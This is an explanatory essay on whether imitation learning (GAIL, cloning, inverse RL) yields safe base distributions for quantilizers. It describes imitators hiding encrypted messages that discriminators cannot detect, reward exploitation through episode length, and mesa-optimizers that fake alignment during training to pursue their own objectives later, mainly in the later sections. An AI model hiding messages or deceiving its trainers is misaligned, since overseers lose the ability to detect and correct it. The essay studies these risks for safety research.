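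A standard GAN discriminator receives only outputs, so it can't detect, for example, whether an imitator's varied choices come from random numbers supplied to it or from its own calculation that merely looks random. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* describes a case where humans produce photos of cat drawings and the imitator produces similar photos with hidden messages in them. If the discriminator can't find the messages, training doesn't penalize them. The imitator has the easier task because it needs only one way to hide a message, while the discriminator has to guard against all of them.

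The same article points out that scoring an imitator by the probability it assigns to the human's actual answer, as cloning does, avoids this problem. Any probability the imitator assigns to drawings with messages leaves less for the drawings humans make, so its score falls whether or not anyone can detect the messages. Adversarial training, however, exposes some failures more clearly. If humans always solve their Sudoku puzzles and the imitator can't, a discriminator that checks the solutions will catch it every time. A probability score is harder to interpret because people may not know how high a good score should be.

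Krueger replied that indistinguishability under an ideal discriminator isn't a realistic expectation for the systems people will try to build in the coming decades, and that it might be possible eventually but probably not on a deadline. Taylor's reasoning still holds as a description of what successful training would provide, but anyone who wants to use a real imitator as a base distribution has to know how far its discriminator fell short of the ideal.

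Rare behavior is a problem even for an excellent discriminator, because training can penalize an action only after the imitator takes it. If an imitator would try to seize control once in a million episodes, it has only about a 10 percent chance of doing so during 100,000 episodes of training. A quantilizer could then make such attempts far more common. Christiano suggests letting Eva veto actions during use, which would help because she could block the first attempt.

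### Reaching the same target without reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning is only a means of fitting the human distribution, other means should work too. Barde, Pineau and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting*, developed one that keeps the adversarial objective and removes the step that trains a policy to maximize reward. They build the discriminator out of two policies, the imitator's current one and a new one that training can adjust. For a course of action τ, the discriminator is

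D(τ) = P_new(τ) / (P_new(τ) + P_old(τ)),

where P_new and P_old are the probabilities that the new and current policies would produce τ. The environment contributes the same factor to both probabilities, so it cancels, and D depends only on how likely each policy is to choose the actions in τ.

The ideal discriminator has the same form, with the human's probability in place of P_new. Training D to classify as accurately as possible therefore moves the new policy toward the human's, whatever the current policy is. In the one-step example with an imitator at 90/10, the ideal scores are 0.44 for A and 0.75 for B, and only a new policy of 70/30 produces them. The new policy then replaces the current one and generates new behavior, and the process repeats.

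On simple control tasks with ten demonstrations each, Barde and colleagues' imitators quickly reached the expert's score and stayed there. GAIL, AIRL and a third method based on reinforcement learning sometimes reached it and then fell back. On simulated robot tasks, where episodes are long or vary greatly in length, scoring whole courses of action worked poorly, but scoring short stretches or single steps worked well. The single-step version assumes, as an approximation, that the imitator and the expert visit each situation equally often, which isn't true until the imitator matches the expert.

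Barde and colleagues also tried Pommerman, a game in which players eliminate each other with bombs, using demonstrations from a program that won a 2018 competition. All three versions of their method and behavioral cloning did better than the methods that use reinforcement learning.

These results are good evidence that this kind of imitation doesn't need a reinforcement-learning step, but weaker evidence that the step is harmless when engineers use it. Two methods that would ideally reach the same policy can still end training with different ones, and GAIL and AIRL were the less stable methods in these experiments. The scores also measure task success, so an imitator could match the expert's score with a different mix of actions.

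A similar shortcut exists for language models. *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (2025) rewrites the ratio that a discriminator would estimate in terms of the model's own probabilities, and fits the model directly to pairs of chosen and rejected responses. In theory, the model learns to imitate the distribution of chosen responses. A quantilizer that used this as its base distribution would start from a different distribution than that of the responses people ordinarily write.

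### Whether training settles at the human's policy

Luo and colleagues prove that GAIL's training can't settle at the human's policy when it includes an entropy bonus. They model training as a system that changes continuously and can settle only where both the policy and the discriminator have stopped changing. When the imitator matches the human and the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, the discriminator stops changing but the policy doesn't. Every action gets the same score, so only the entropy bonus still affects the policy, and it favors more randomness. An imitator that started out identical to the human would therefore drift away from the human's policy, even with unlimited data and a network of unlimited capacity.

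Maximum entropy IRL avoids this problem because its learned reward, unlike GAIL's, is not flat at an exact match.

The size of the drift depends on the weight of the entropy bonus. In the one-step example with an ideal discriminator, a weight of 0.1 moves the resting point from 70/30 to about 67/33. The probability of a rare action can change by a much larger factor. Suppose a human takes a disastrous action once in a million attempts and otherwise always takes the same safe action. With a weight of 0.1, the imitator's resting point is to take the disastrous action about once in a thousand attempts. With a weight of 0.01, the rate is only about a third higher than the human's. An entropy bonus that hardly changes the imitator's typical behavior could therefore make it unsuitable as a base distribution.

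Luo and colleagues prove that removing the entropy bonus makes the human's policy a point where training can stay once again. They prefer to keep the bonus because it helps the imitator explore and prevents overfitting. Removing it also doesn't ensure that training reaches the human's policy. Barde and colleagues ran GAIL without an entropy bonus, and its performance still dropped at times. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* reports that GAIL's policies stayed more random than an agent trained on the simulator's true reward, and attributes this to another source of randomness, GAIL's tendency to reward even near-random behavior.

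Luo and colleagues' full correction pushes the discriminator's output toward 0.5 and cancels the effect of the entropy bonus on the policy. They prove that training with both parts converges to an exact match if it starts close enough to one. The proof covers only a simplified setting in which each episode lasts a single step. In longer tasks, changing the policy in one situation affects how often the imitator reaches all the others, so their method of proof no longer applies.

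The part that corrects the policy also requires the human's action probabilities, which the imitator is supposed to learn. The practical version, C-GAIL, therefore corrects only the discriminator, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that it has no convergence guarantee even for one-step tasks. It also can't remove the drift, because when the imitator exactly matches the human, the discriminator's correction is zero and the entropy bonus still acts on the policy.

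Even so, on five simulated robot tasks, adding the correction to a strong variant of GAIL more than halved the distance between the states the imitator visited and those the expert visited. On one task, in which a robot arm reaches for a target, the uncorrected imitator's score kept spiking after it had matched the expert's score, while the corrected imitator's score did not. Luo and colleagues estimated the distances from 100 episodes of each policy, enough to compare typical behavior but far too few to reveal a one-in-a-million disaster.

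## The view that the learned reward leaves its mark on behavior

People who take this second view mostly accept Ho and Ermon's proof, which describes an ideal imitator. They claim that training falls short of this ideal in particular directions, set by the learned reward, so the finished imitator is biased. Some of them also helped make the case for imitation. Christiano, for example, devised the game of Hugh, Arthur and Eva, and also wrote one of the clearest accounts of how imitation can go wrong.

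### An imitator that can't do what the human does

Christiano's essay *Against mimicry* describes a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95 percent of the time, taking about 3 seconds, and the rest of the time the pile collapses. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in nearly the same way as the person. Christiano points out that, by many natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time.

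The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which GAIL's training reduces, is one of these measures. It compares each of two distributions with a half-and-half mixture of both and averages the results. If the robot always fails, the mixture is 47.5 percent fast stacking and 52.5 percent failure, and the divergence in bits is

½[0.95 log₂(0.95/0.475) + 0.05 log₂(0.05/0.525)] + ½ log₂(1/0.525) ≈ 0.855.

A robot that always stacks slowly never does anything the person does, so its divergence is 1 bit, the maximum. The same formula covers the cases in between:

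| Robot's behavior | Divergence from the person |
|---|---|
| Always stacks slowly | 1.000 bits |
| Stacks slowly 95%, fails 5% | 0.950 bits |
| Stacks slowly 50%, fails 50% | 0.879 bits |
| Always fails | 0.855 bits |

GAIL's rewards also favor failure over slow stacking. The person never stacks slowly, so an ideal discriminator gives slow stacking a score of 0 and a reward of 0. Even when the robot fails every time, failure scores 0.05/1.05, or about 0.048, and earns a reward of about 0.05. Training therefore never moves the robot back toward stacking. This result depends on the choice of measure. If the discriminator were trained only to maximize its accuracy, it would be right 97.5 percent of the time against either of the last two robots in the table and against the one that fails 5 percent of the time, so the robot would gain nothing from the extra failures.

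This robot does only what the person sometimes does, yet it fails 20 times as often. If a failed attempt can hurt someone, the expected harm is also 20 times the person's. If the person failed 1 percent of the time, the factor would be 100, although the reward for failing would drop to about 0.01 and might be too small to detect amid the noise of real training. A quantilizer can't help, because the base distribution contains no successful attempts to select.

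Christiano's answer is to fall back on maximization. Engineers could infer a reward by IRL and optimize it, or maximize a rater's score for how well the robot's actions reproduce the intended behavior. Christiano calls this response sensible and the only one people really understood at the time, but he still hoped to repair direct imitation. With maximization, the robot would stack the blocks, but it would stack them slowly, which the person never does, so the person's safety record would no longer be evidence that the robot's behavior is safe.

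For a quantilizer, it is better to change the demonstrations. One way is to have a person operate the robot's own arm by remote control, so that they can't stack faster than the arm allows. In a companion essay on Arbital, Christiano also suggests letting a human steer an AI-controlled avatar with instructions such as "move to point X", or searching for a course of action close to the human's that the discriminator can't identify as human. A human still chooses what happens in the first two methods, but a search chooses part of it in the third.

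### Rewards that cover only some features

Many IRL methods consider only a limited class of rewards. Ho and Ermon write the goal of these "apprenticeship learning" methods as

min over π of max over c in C of ( E_π[c] − E_human[c] ),

where C is the class of allowed cost functions. The algorithm finds the cost on which the imitator compares worst with the human, and improves the imitator on it. Success means that the imitator does at least as well as the human on every cost in C. That isn't the same as acting like the human.

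In feature matching, the weights on the features can be positive or negative, so the imitator has to match the human's average for each feature exactly. Suppose a driver makes half of all trips at 20 miles per hour and half at 30, and average speed is the only feature. An imitator matches if it always drives at 25, or if it makes half its trips at 10 and half at 40. If the car can go at any speed up to 100, the most random policy with an average of 25, which an entropy bonus would favor, exceeds 60 about 9 percent of the time.

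Another class allows only positive weights, so the imitator can gain by incurring lower costs than the human. Say the costs are travel time and fuel, and the human's trip takes 30 minutes and uses 2 liters. An imitator that rolls through stop signs might take 27 minutes and use 1.8 liters. It does better on every cost in the class, because none of them accounts for stop signs.

Ho and Ermon say the method fails because it has to encode the human's behavior as a cost function from C and then recover a policy from it. If no function in C explains the behavior well, the recovered policy won't resemble that behavior. Restricted classes are still attractive because they work with large networks. An earlier method with a restricted class, which Ho and Ermon built on, trained neural network policies in environments with hundreds of observation dimensions.

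GAIL was meant to overcome the limits of a short list of features by using a neural network discriminator, which can express far more costs. Those costs are still limited to what the network can learn to distinguish. An engineer can read a list of features and notice that stop signs are missing, but it is much harder to find such a gap by inspecting a network's weights.

### The balance between reward and entropy

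In a one-step task, a reward equal to the logarithm of the human's probability for each action reproduces the human's choices if the entropy bonus has its full weight. Doubling the reward squares those probabilities before they are rescaled to sum to 1. A 70/30 split becomes 0.49 to 0.09, or about 84/16. Halving the reward instead turns the 70/30 split into about 60/40.

Doubling the reward makes rare actions rarer. An action that the human takes once in a million attempts becomes roughly a one-in-a-trillion action, so this tilt can make a base distribution safer than the human. It can also make the distribution less useful, because good ideas can be rare too. In the earlier example, the human chose plans A, B, C and D with probabilities of 5, 15, 30 and 50 percent, and A was the best. Doubling the reward cuts A to 0.7 percent. A 0.1-quantilizer would then pick A only 7 percent of the time,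 down from 50 percent, and would pick C, which it never chose before, almost a third of the time.

Sharpening can also make harm more likely when the harm comes from repeating a common action. Suppose an operator skips a safety check 70 percent of the time, and an accident happens only if the operator skips ten in a row. The operator does this with probability 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8 percent. An imitator that skips each check 84 percent of the time skips all ten about 18 percent of the time, more than six times as often.

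A running IRL algorithm that could choose any reward would correct one that was too strong. The tilt appears when someone changes the entropy weight after fixing the reward, or when the reward class limits how large a reward can be. Ho and Ermon note that multiplying every cost in the class by a constant changes the relative strength of the entropy term, which drops out as the constant goes to infinity. A tight limit on rewards makes the entropy term relatively stronger, so rare actions become more common. For example, reproducing a 70/30 split takes a reward gap of 0.85, and if the class allows a gap of at most 0.5, the imitator settles at about 62/38. Engineers can avoid both problems by storing the entropy weight with the reward and by allowing rewards large enough to reproduce the human's strongest preferences.

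### Rewards that pay for longer or shorter episodes

GAIL's usual reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so an imitator can collect more reward by prolonging a task. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a task that has only a start, a middle and a goal. The expert goes from start to middle to goal, while the imitator returns from the middle to the start once before going on to the goal.

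An ideal discriminator gives the move from start to middle a score of 0.5, because that move makes up half of the expert's moves and half of the imitator's. The final move scores 2/3, because it makes up half of the expert's moves but only a quarter of the imitator's. The backward move scores 0. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10, or about 1.78. The looping route has a higher return, about 2.44, even though the discriminator has already adapted to it.

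Ho and Ermon's proof is still valid because it concerns tasks that never end. A task that ends fits the proof if the agent moves to a final state and stays there forever, and the occupancy measure includes the time spent there. An imitator that loops reaches the final state late and spends too little time there, which a discriminator could penalize. Many implementations leave the final state out and give it a reward of zero, so any positive reward is better than finishing.

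The alternative reward log D is never positive, so each step lowers the total reward, and an imitator can gain by ending the episode early, for instance by falling over. AIRL's reward can take either sign, but an untrained imitator is easy to tell apart from the expert, so most of its early rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that such imitators commonly learn to end the episode instead of imitating the expert.

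In one experiment on the Hopper task, an agent given only a fixed positive reward, from an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for everything, reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than behavioral cloning. Cloning was at some disadvantage because the experiment kept only every twentieth step of the demonstrations. Even so, a fairly good score on a task that rewards survival is weak evidence that an imitator has learned anything from the expert.

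Kostrikov and colleagues then tried tasks in which speed matters. A simulated robot arm had to reach one of three blocks as quickly as possible, or push one block next to another. People demonstrated the tasks in virtual reality. With GAIL's usual reward and 600 demonstrations, the imitator failed completely. The corrected algorithm marks the final state with an extra input, includes that state in the discriminator's training data, and learns a reward for it as it does for any other state. It quickly learned to imitate the people.

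The algorithm could also introduce a different tilt because, to reduce the amount of practice needed, it trains the discriminator on stored behavior from all earlier versions of the imitator. The discriminator therefore compares the human with a mixture of old and new policies. If half the stored choices came from an earlier imitator at 90/10 and half from the current one, the mixture matches a 70/30 human only when the current imitator overshoots to 50/50. Weighting the stored samples would correct this, but the weights are hard to estimate, and Kostrikov and colleagues found that the algorithm worked well without them. The overshoot should also shrink as newer behavior replaces the old.

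Reward shape affects more than the length of an episode. The search for better reward functions in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* used the language model GPT-4.1-mini and covered 200 candidates. For each candidate, the researchers trained an imitator on a small version of the game Space Invaders and measured how far its behavior was from the expert's. The winner was

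r(x) = 0.5 · sigmoid(x) · [tanh(x) + 1],

where x is the logarithm of the ratio between the expert's and the imitator's frequencies for a given action in a given situation. On the game used for the search, it reduced the distance to the expert by 20 percent compared with GAIL and raised the normalized score by 12.5 percent. It also did better than GAIL on other games and on simulated robot tasks.

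The discovered function seems to do better than GAIL's because it gives poor imitation a much smaller share of the reward for an exact match. At x = −2, which the researchers associate with nearly random behavior, the imitator takes an action about seven times as often as the expert does. GAIL's reward there is still 18 percent of its value at an exact match, compared with less than 1 percent for the discovered function.

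The discovered function is never negative, so it still rewards longer episodes. The experiments used fixed-length episodes for the robot tasks but not for the games, where fixed lengths hurt performance. Mostly negative rewards did badly on the games, probably because they encouraged agents to end episodes early. The function also has no theoretical guarantee, and it beat GAIL with only three of the five discriminator regularization methods tested. Imitators trained with it ended up about as random as an agent trained on the true reward. That is a good sign when the expert is a trained agent, as it was here, but humans vary more, and the experiments don't show whether the function would preserve that variety.

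### What the discriminator misses or misuses

If a discriminator can't distinguish two actions, it gives them the same score, and training no longer controls how the imitator chooses between them. Suppose an electrician wires a socket safely in all but one of a million jobs, and the discriminator can't distinguish safe from unsafe wiring. With any entropy bonus, the imitator does best by choosing each half the time. This raises the chance of unsafe wiring from one in a million to one in two, although the discriminator might still give the imitator a perfect score.

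A more capable discriminator would catch bad wiring, but some differences are hard to detect at any level of ability. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that hides messages in cat pictures. If it encrypts the messages with a third party's public key and puts them in the lowest-order bits of the image, which would otherwise be random, an overseer without the private key has no effective way to find them, even if the overseer is more intelligent than the system. Their other example is a system that writes novels by plagiarizing old ones, which is hard to detect because rewording a passage takes much less work than searching all of literature for its source.

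Training does not reward hidden messages, however, so they would need another cause, such as the imitator having acquired its own objective. Plagiarism is easier to explain, because copying may be the simplest way to produce prose that passes as human.

A discriminator can also rely on a feature that has nothing to do with the human's behavior. Taylor and colleagues retell a parable about a network that the US Army supposedly trained to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. The network learned to judge brightness instead, because all the Soviet tanks had been photographed on sunny days and all the American ones on cloudy days. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told them of a similar case in his own laboratory, where a classifier identified bugs on microscope slides by the size of the bubbles. In an ordinary classifier this fault only causes mistakes, but in adversarial imitation,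 reinforcement learning trains the imitator to produce whatever the discriminator associates with humans. If the human demonstrations of driving were all made in sunshine, an imitator might learn to choose sunny streets.

Continued training corrects some of this. Once the imitator drives on sunny streets as often as the human did, sunshine no longer distinguishes the two, and the discriminator has to use something else. But training can't stop the discriminator from relying on a feature that the imitator is unable to change. If the imitator practices under a simulated cloudy sky, brightness will always distinguish it from the human, so the discriminator may never learn about driving.

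One remedy is a classifier that can recognize when its data are ambiguous. Taylor and colleagues discuss KWIK ("knows what it knows"), a framework in which a learner answers only when all the hypotheses that still fit its data agree, and otherwise asks a human. Such a learner would ask about a Soviet tank on a cloudy day. But in 2016 they knew of efficient versions only for simple sets of hypotheses, and the guarantees require one of the hypotheses to be correct. For plagiarism and similar problems, they describe Christiano's suggestion that the system produce a report with each output, such as a list of the works a story draws on. They add that it isn't clear what the report should contain when nobody has anticipated the offense.

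### Optimizing a saved reward

The largest tilts can arise when someone keeps the learned reward and trains a new policy to maximize it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents this as a normal use of IRL.

Suppose a person drives in traffic at between 20 and 30 miles per hour, and each extra mile per hour makes a speed 10 percent more likely. A reward that increases with speed explains these choices very well. A policy that maximizes this reward would drive at 100 on an empty road in a car that can go that fast. Randomness offers little protection, since a policy with the full entropy bonus, choosing among whole-number speeds from 20 to 100, would still exceed 30 about 99.9 percent of the time.

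The problem comes from extending the reward beyond the demonstrations. In traffic, nobody could go faster than 30, so the data don't show whether the person would want to. If the person could have driven at 100 and the algorithm took this into account, the absence of high speeds would be evidence that the person didn't want to drive that fast. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues found that rewards from maximum entropy methods overfit to the demonstrations and give little useful guidance in situations the demonstrations don't cover. They propose a different training objective that generalizes better.

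Learned rewards can also work well. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012) describes a test with human drivers in a simulator. From sixteen 13-second examples, an algorithm learned rewards for an aggressive driver, an evasive one and a tailgater. Policies based on those rewards resembled other recordings of the same styles in average speed and time spent close to other cars. The policies and those recordings started from the same situations, so the test is evidence about familiar traffic and doesn't show how the policies would drive on an empty road.

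Some researchers want the new policy to outperform the human demonstrator. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) say that earlier IRL methods have a critical flaw, which is that they rarely do much better than the demonstrator. Their method looks for a reward that explains a ranking of demonstrations from worse to better. Policies trained on that reward often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) shows that the new policy is guaranteed to improve on the demonstrator if the demonstrator is far enough from optimal, the error in the learned reward is small, and the new policy visits situations about as often as an optimal policy would.

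Doubling the best human score is a warning sign for a base distribution. The guarantee also covers only the task's true reward, but a quantilizer is meant to protect against costs that this reward leaves out.

A partial remedy is to keep many candidate rewards instead of one. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that can draw 100,000 plausible rewards for an Atari game in five minutes on a laptop. Engineers can then evaluate a policy under all of them and calculate a high-confidence bound on its performance. This can expose a policy that scores well only by exploiting errors in one reward. In the driving example, some candidates might favor 100 miles per hour while others penalize it heavily, and this disagreement would be a reason not to trust the policy. But if all the candidates use the same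 inadequate features, they may share the same error.

### Humans who don't maximize a reward

Taylor and colleagues object that IRL makes a "faulty assumption" by treating people as optimizing a reward when they are often "irrational, ill-informed, incompetent, and immoral". Most versions of IRL allow for random mistakes, but human mistakes tend to follow patterns.

Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, give the example of Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and puts it off until the last. A rational person who cared about the paper would write it on the first day. After six days of delay, an IRL model that assumes rationality with random errors assigns a very high probability to Alice not caring about it. When she writes it, the model treats her whole record as random, and the probability returns to roughly its initial value. A model that allows for procrastination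 never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

Missing information causes similar errors. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an algorithm that assumes the person knew it was closed may infer that they like walking. Accurate predictions don't rule out such mistakes. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who does something boring for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts correctly 99 percent of the time, and a model that correctly attributes the boring work to the goal but gets a few details wrong could do worse.

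Researchers have tried to learn people's biases along with their rewards. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) reports that learning how the demonstrator plans could work better than assuming the wrong kind of planning, but that the approximate planner the method needed lost more accuracy than the learning gained. Mindermann and Armstrong argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that when nobody knows how rational an agent is, even complete knowledge of its behavior doesn't determine its reward, and that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* drops the assumption that demonstrators are nearly optimal and aims for behavior the demonstrator would find acceptable.

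This objection is serious for anyone who wants to know what people value, but it matters less for a base distribution. If the reward can depend on the day, an algorithm that keeps adjusting it until the imitator's behavior matches Alice's can reproduce her procrastination with a reward unrelated to her wishes. The imitator writes the paper on the ninth day, as she does. If engineers instead save the reward inferred after six days and maximize it, the new policy never writes the paper.

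## The view that training can put an optimizer inside the imitator

On the third view, a trained network might search for plans that serve an objective of its own, and act like the human only where doing so serves that objective. Engineers can find a tilt if they compare enough of the imitator's behavior with the human's, but that comparison could miss an optimizer of this kind. David Krueger raised this possibility for imitators in January 2019, and Hubinger and colleagues published a general account of mesa-optimizers that June.

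### Why training might produce an internal search

Doing well in many different situations takes a certain amount of selection, because most possible policies do badly. Hubinger and colleagues measure selection in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining policies. Training can do all of this selection in advance by building good heuristics into the network, or it can produce a network that does some of the selection itself by searching for a good action when a situation arises.

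Suppose training can supply P bits in total, and there are N kinds of situation that each need a completely different policy. Building a network that can do x bits of search uses up f(x) of the P bits. The selection available in each kind of situation is then

(P − f(x))/N + x.

Training has to divide its remaining bits among all N kinds of situation, but the network can apply its whole search to whichever one it encounters. If each bit of search takes 50 bits to build and N is 10, adding one takes 5 bits away from the habits for each kind of situation, so habits are the better use of bits. If N is 500, adding one takes away only 0.1 bits, so search is better. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable simplifications, but they think it gives a reason to expect mesa-optimizers in sufficiently varied environments.

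A preference for simple solutions has a similar effect. A list of every turn in a long maze takes more information to store than a general program for solving mazes, so training might find the program even if training uses only one maze. A limit on computing time has the opposite effect, because search is slower than using stored habits.

Imitating people seems to call for search, because people face varied situations and often plan. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting human behavior might require a process like human judgment inside the network, "complete with internal motives", and that a network able to reason about other people's planning could use the same machinery to plan for itself. This argument depends on the task, so it applies to a cloned imitator as much as to an adversarial one. Hubinger and colleagues write mainly about reinforcement learning, but they think mesa-optimizers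 could plausibly appear in GANs as well, and GAIL combines reinforcement learning with GAN-style training.

Training, rather than the designers, selects a mesa-optimizer's objective. It keeps whatever objective produces good results during training, and several may do equally well. In one of Hubinger and colleagues' examples, an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to seek doors or to seek red things. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, an agent that seeks red things will plan skillful routes to the wrong places, whereas an agent that had only learned habits would be more likely to fail clumsily.

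They also describe an extreme case they call deceptive alignment. A mesa-optimizer with a different objective might understand how training works and satisfy the training objective so that training doesn't change it and it can pursue its own objective later. Such an imitator would act like the human for as long as it expected further training.

### Imitating someone who plans

Krueger's post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* applies this to human decisions. If engineers train a flexible network to imitate those decisions, and training favors simple explanations, the network should come to approximate the process that produced them, which includes planning. The network probably won't recover that process exactly, so it might plan toward goals that the human doesn't have.

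In Krueger's example, a person plans over a limited period and an imitator learns to plan without the limit. A shop manager might think one season ahead and not care what the shop could become in fifty years. A planner with no time limit would have reason to gather money and influence now, because over fifty years they help with almost any goal. Krueger names behavioral cloning as a method that could produce such a planner, so the worry doesn't depend on an inner loop. Krueger also notes that the problem might not matter much, because small errors in the imitation may be harmless and engineers could restrict the network to forms that can't plan.

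Michael Cohen, another AI researcher, objected in the discussion that followed. He considered an ideal predictor that starts with many hypotheses about the human and updates them by Bayes' rule. Under some of these hypotheses, the human plans with superhuman ability toward a certain goal. Such hypotheses may be simple, but for most goals they imply that the human will do something drastic, such as taking over the world. The recorded human did nothing like that, so the predictor discards them.

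This can happen quickly. Suppose a superhuman hypothesis starts out a million times as probable as the correct one, but assigns each ordinary action the human takes only a tenth as much probability. After six actions the two hypotheses are equally probable, and after twelve the superhuman one is a millionth as probable as the correct one. Cohen accepted that a hypothesis of human-like planning toward a slightly wrong goal could last longer. Such a planner would have roughly human abilities, so it is much less alarming than the one Krueger had in mind.

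Krueger thought this was a very good argument but wasn't sure it settled the matter, because neural networks don't weigh every hypothesis from the start. Krueger pictured them discovering general patterns in jumps and memorizing whatever those patterns didn't yet explain. A network might discover planning in one jump and plan without human limits until it later learned that humans plan over short periods, with rough rules of thumb and many restrictions.

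The danger during that period depends partly on the training method. A cloned network is only assigning probabilities to actions that a human has already taken, and it doesn't act until someone deploys it. An adversarial imitator acts throughout training. This may not matter if it practices in a simulator, but if it practices with real equipment or real users, its actions would have real effects during the risky period. With either method, engineers could also stop training too soon.

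Cohen agreed with Krueger that a good imitator should contain a mesa-optimizer. Humans are optimizers, although weak, lazy and cautious ones, and Cohen thought something would have gone very wrong if an imitator of humans were not. On this account, a quantilizer's designer needs to know whether the imitator's internal search has kept the human's limits, and shouldn't reject the imitator just because it searches.

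### Cohen and Hutter's defense

Cohen developed the reply further with Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025). They argue that an advanced supervised learner that imitates humans would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept extinction. An imitator that took total control and accepted extinction would be a terrible imitation and easy to tell from a human, whereas an advanced imitator should imitate well. This resembles Taylor's argument from indistinguishability, but it concerns training without a discriminator.

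Most of the paper answers arguments for the opposite conclusion. One is Krueger's, which Cohen and Hutter restate as the claim that "do X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "do X as a human would". They reply that a predictor has to explain its whole dataset. Even if a few human actions were optimal, it would be awkward to explain most of the data as human choices and those few as optimal plans for particular goals. They also think the argument mixes up two kinds of competence. A person who spends hours on the wording of a paper is competent in the ordinary sense, but that is clearly different from taking over the world to make sure the paper succeeds.

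Cohen and Hutter argue that a network probably wouldn't settle on the optimal explanation by accident just because it lies close to the human one. Training selects explanations by how well they fit the data, so if a small change would improve the fit, an advanced learning algorithm will probably make it.

Another argument, which Cohen and Hutter attribute to Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that an imitator able to simulate human planning must contain a planning subroutine, which may discover the advantages of controlling people. They reply that such a subroutine takes in a goal, possible actions and a model of their effects, and returns a plan. A plan for manufacturing computers might involve sending emails and moving money, but no emails go out unless something else carries out the plan. An imitator needs the subroutine only to work out what a human would do next.

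A third worry is that part of the network might direct the rest toward accurate predictions, and then seize outside resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter doubt that this part would connect its choices to the outside world. In its experience, its choices have affected only a computation that ends when the prediction is complete. A model limited to this computation explains all of the part's observations, and is simpler than one in which its choices also change events on Earth.

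They make two replies to the argument about deceptive alignment. One is that a planner inside an imitator has no reason to believe that the world will continue after the next change to the network's parameters. People find such a belief natural because their survival depends on it, but the planner exists only because it helps predict the next human action, which doesn't require anything to exist afterwards.

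The other reply is that the planner adds nothing to the network's performance in training. A deceptive network must contain something that works out how a human would act, since it has to imitate well during training. Its planner then decides whether to use that answer, and during training it always decides to. Cohen and Hutter argue that a constant "yes" would do the same job, so training should replace the planner with one and put its parameters to better use. They compare this to a network that learns to identify both pictures and music and is then trained only on pictures. Its ability to identify music fades as its parameters adapt to pictures.

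Cohen and Hutter don't consider this last argument conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. If the planner and the imitating part share parameters, the pressure to remove the planner is harder to work out, though they still expect that pressure to exist.

### Which premises hold for an adversarial imitator

Cohen and Hutter limit their claim to supervised learners. They point out that Hubinger and colleagues illustrate deceptive alignment only with model-free reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from reward without an explicit model of its environment. They think studying one algorithm teaches us little about another. By the same standard, Cohen and Hutter's defense doesn't automatically cover GAIL, which trains its imitator by model-free reinforcement learning.

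Cohen and Hutter's basic argument carries over fairly well to adversarial imitation, since Ho and Ermon's ideal imitator also matches the human. Cohen and Hutter say the danger comes from long-term planning agents trained to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. An adversarial imitator uses the learning method they worry about, but it is rewarded for being human-like.

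The reply to Krueger is weaker in this setting. In cloning, every recorded action tests the network, because any probability it gives to a drastic action instead lowers its score. An adversarial imitator loses reward for a drastic action only if it takes the action in training and the discriminator notices. Suppose it imitates an office worker inside a simulated office with no outside email or bank account. The real worker could have misused both but didn't, and a clone trained on the worker's real records would learn from that. In the simulator, a planner without human limits might never have an opportunity to misuse them, so training might not expose it. Cloning would have the same gap if the worker had recorded the demonstrations in the simulator.

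Their point about a planner that never sees its choices affect the outside world fails almost completely for adversarial imitation. A cloned network's prediction doesn't affect the next situation in its training data, because the human's recorded action already determined that situation. An adversarial imitator's actions change what it sees next, and its reward depends on the results. This training therefore encourages the network to represent how its actions affect the environment.

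That credit is limited. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps later counts for about 37 percent of its full value, and a reward 1,000 steps later for about 0.004 percent. Episodes also end, and an imitator without memory between episodes never observes how one affects another. Training therefore favors planning within an episode, but deceptive alignment requires concern for what happens after the next parameter change, which training doesn't directly favor. Cohen and Hutter's reply still applies on this point if the end of the episode replaces the end of the prediction. The reply would be weaker if engineers used very long episodes or gave the imitator a lasting memory.

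Cohen and Hutter's argument that training would remove a useless planner also needs changes. An adversarial imitator earns reward for recovering from its own mistakes, such as drifting over the edge of a lane. Copying a remembered human action helps little there, so training would preserve and improve a planner that can find a way back. The useless part in their example is the decision about whether to imitate, and training might still remove that as a separate step. But a single planner could pursue a further objective by working out what the discriminator rewards and finding actions that earn that reward. Such a planner does necessary work at every step, so the comparison with a rock no longer applies.

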